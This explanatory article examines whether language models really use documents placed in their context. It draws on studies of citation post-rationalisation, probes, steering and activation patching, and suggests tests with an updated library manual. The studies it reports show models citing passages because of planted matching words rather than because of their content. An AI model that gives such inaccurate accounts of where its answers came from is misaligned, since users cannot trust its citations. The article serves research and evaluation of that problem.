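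Researchers gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations, a set of questions with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The bare phrase supports no claim, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

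Wallat and colleagues' highest figure is how often one model, Command R+, cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, counting only answers in which the original phrase reappeared. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added the altered passage to a correct citation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as the share of citations in current systems that are post-rationalised, and Wallat and colleagues' abstract also suggests this, but the experiment did not measure that share.

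Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on four models with 7 billion parameters, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one example, a model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its context.

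Before any special training in search, the model moved its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. Three versions of the model received further training that rewarded finding correct answers, but none cited more faithfully, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The experiment could have missed a change of less than about 7 points, but it provides no evidence that training for correct answers also makes citations trustworthy.

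Khan and Bhuyan also show how easily such a test can mislead. In one test, they chose passages that the model already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without planted words was 100%. When they planted words in these passages, the new answers cited them 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like severe post-rationalisation to a reader who didn't know the original rate. For their main result, the rate without planted words was zero.

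Both experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that its answers came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and cited the wrong one the second time. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following an instruction to answer from the passages, one of which now contained the words. They did not check individual cases by hand to see how often this happened.

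A model could write the old Tarnpay call, `charge`, from memory and cite the new manual's page on payments, which also mentions amounts and currencies. If the page includes a note that `create_payment` replaces `charge`, a programmer who searches it for `charge` will even find the word.

### What an exact quotation adds

A quotation is easier to check than a citation because a programmer can search the file for it. If a model quotes a full sentence from a manual written after its training ended, the sentence was almost certainly in its context. Quotations from older public text are weaker evidence because models can also repeat their training data word for word. A Tarnpay sentence that is the same in both manuals could therefore come from training data. Wallat and colleagues mention a score that other researchers developed to measure word-for-word repetition of training data.

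A model that quotes a new sentence from a document has received the text, but may not have used it to answer the question. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model answered less accurately when the input was long, even when it could recite the facts it needed. Similarly, a model could quote the sentence that requires `request_id` and then omit the parameter from its code.

### Probes that look inside a model

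Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also examine its internal state. A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe is a small separate program that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

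P = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, then test it on new ones. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information in a simple form, though the model may not use it.

Bae and colleagues trained probes on their three small Llama 3 models, using the activations for the first token of each answer. They wanted to tell answers based on memory from answers based on the prompt. Probes that they trained and tested on the same kind of task were more than 97% accurate in the later layers. The researchers then trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested them on the programming exercises. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing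 would score 50%:

| Layer | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|
| 18 | 56.48% |
| 19 | 63.07% |
| 20 | 80.65% |
| 21 | 72.66% |
| Nearly all others | About 50% |

The researchers found the 80.65% peak by testing every layer on the code examples. Someone with a new task would not know in advance which layer to trust. In the two smaller models, the best layers reached only about 60%. One layer of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 28%, so its probe, trained on factual questions, usually mislabeled the code examples.

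The probes may also have learned whether a prompt contained a contradiction, which is slightly different from what Bae and colleagues describe and doesn't reveal which source the model followed. Half of the code prompts contained a statement that contradicted the model's memory, so a probe that gave every prompt the same label would score exactly 50%, and many layers did. If the labels had recorded which source each answer followed, such a probe should have scored well above or below 50%, because the models mostly kept using the old code.

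### Steering a model towards one source

Bae and colleagues also tried to change which source the models followed, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a contradiction, and kept the part that the probe responded to. They then added this part to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model wrote its answer. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer had not followed the chosen source before steering but did afterward.

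The probe trained on factual questions steered the largest model's code towards memory 25.0% of the time and towards the prompt 9.2% of the time, for an overall success rate of 12.6%. In the paper's abstract, 12.6% is described as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results it is a plain success rate with no baseline given. Probes trained on code also rarely steered this model towards the prompt, succeeding 10.5% and 5.7% of the time on two sets of exercises. A programmer with an updated manual would want to steer the model towards the prompt, which the method usually failed to do.

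### Attention heads that change roles

Each layer also contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Some researchers have looked for heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory. Bae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which disabling heads of either type could change how a model handled a contradiction between the two.

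Fouilhé and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by another team in which these "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Adjusting one head therefore may not reliably steer a model, and the effects of adjusting several do not simply add up. A head that favoured the context in a test about capitals could favour memory when the model writes a call to Tarnpay.

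Inferring an answer's source from the words an attention head attends to most is also risky. Bae and colleagues found that these patterns often did not match the answers. On the Olympic questions, the models attended heavily to irrelevant words while still relying strongly on the prompt.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* used a more direct method, activation patching, to study what leads Llama 3.1 8B to add a citation. The researchers ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation.

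One important signal was a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. Disrupting a single head could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences. This suggests that citing may depend partly on a separate process from the one that produces the answer, which would help explain why a few planted words can move a citation.

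After identifying the components, the researchers amplified them by a factor of 1.2, and the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed. On harder questions that required several documents, the same change raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The main experiment used short documents and a single sentence pattern, so its results may not apply to how models cite long manuals.

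### From small open models to commercial ones

Probing and patching require access to a model's activations. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude return only text, so only their makers could run these tests. A probe trained on one model also can't simply be moved to another, because its weights fit the first model's activations.

The general findings may not apply to other models either. Bae and colleagues' results changed considerably between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in the same family. Training after the first stage can also have opposite effects on different models. Across the six kinds of fact that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in one version of Ministral. The experiments show that a model's activations can contain information about its sources, but they can't show how often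 a current commercial model uses an uploaded manual or which of its layers would reveal that use.

### Asking for a detail found only in the document

Users of commercial products can still compare answers. The comparison is cleaner if they repeat each test several times in new conversations, keep the question's wording the same, and turn off web search so the model can't find the documentation elsewhere.

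Suppose that, according to Tarnpay's version 4 manual, the library returns error `TP-3107` when a program sends the same payment twice. A programmer uploads the manual and asks which error a repeated payment produces. A model trained before version 4 can't have memorised the code and is very unlikely to guess it, so if it answers `TP-3107`, it almost certainly used the manual. A correct answer of `request_id` to some other question would be weaker evidence, because the name is ordinary enough to guess.

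If the model answers `TP-3107`, the sentence containing that code reached it. The entry for `create_payment` may still be missing, since a product that retrieves passages could have found only the one on errors. As a better test for that entry, the programmer can add a made-up code, such as "check code heron-4172", right beside it and ask the model for the code. Adding more codes at the start, middle and end of the file would help show whether the product had cut the file short.

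If the model can't find the check code, the passage may never have reached it, or the product's search may have missed it. If it gives a different code, it has probably guessed or misread the manual. A correct answer doesn't show that the model will use the manual when it writes a program, where it could still write `charge`.

A programmer usually can't edit a linked page, but can ask about an arbitrary detail near the bottom that did not appear in version 3.

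### Changing one parameter name in a copy

Replacing `request_id` with `retry_label` throughout a copy of the manual, as described earlier, tests whether the model used the manual as well as whether it received it. The programmer then asks a model whose training ended before version 4 to write code that takes a payment.

| Parameter or function in the answer | What it suggests | What remains unknown |
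|---|---|---|
| `retry_label` | The model took this name from the copy | Whether it would follow the manual against its memory |
| `request_id` | The name came from somewhere else, such as an earlier message or a place the edit missed, or was a guess | Whether the model also used the copy |
| `charge` | The model relied on memory | Whether the new entry was missing or ignored |

The check code helps interpret the last row. If the model can report a code placed beside the `create_payment` entry but still writes `charge`, it probably received the entry but did not follow it.

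The parameter `request_id` is new in version 4, so the model has no memorised name for it. Changing `currency` to `money_code` is a harder test because the model learned `currency` from version 3. If it writes `money_code`, it has followed the manual instead of its memory. If it keeps `currency`, it may have ignored the manual, or it may have read the change and treated it as a mistake.

As in Khan and Bhuyan's control, the programmer should also run the test with the unedited manual. If the model includes `request_id` in only seven out of ten answers with the original, then including `retry_label` in seven out of ten with the copy is no sign that it ignored the edit. The edited names won't work with the real library, so the programmer should delete the copy afterwards.

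### Removing the document and asking again

The programmer can also ask the same question with and without the manual. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this comparison:

score = Pr(claim | document present) − Pr(claim | document removed)

The score is the probability that the model makes a claim when it has the document, minus the probability when it doesn't. Suppose the programmer asks ten times each way and gets these results:

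| Correct detail in the code | With the manual | Without the manual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_payment` with `request_id` | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Amount in cents | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.3 |
| `currency` | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The score of 0.9 is strong evidence that the model got the new call right because of the manual. With so few attempts, the 0.3 for the amount could easily be due to chance. The score of 0 for `currency` means the model didn't need the manual to get the name right, though it may still have read the name there.

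If the model wrote `create_payment` without the manual, the programmer should check whether the name came from another source, such as a web search, saved notes from earlier conversations or training data that is more recent than expected.

A high score also doesn't show which part of the manual mattered. To find out, the programmer can delete only the reference entry for `create_payment` and ask again. If the model still writes the correct call, another part of the manual, such as the payments tutorial, was enough.
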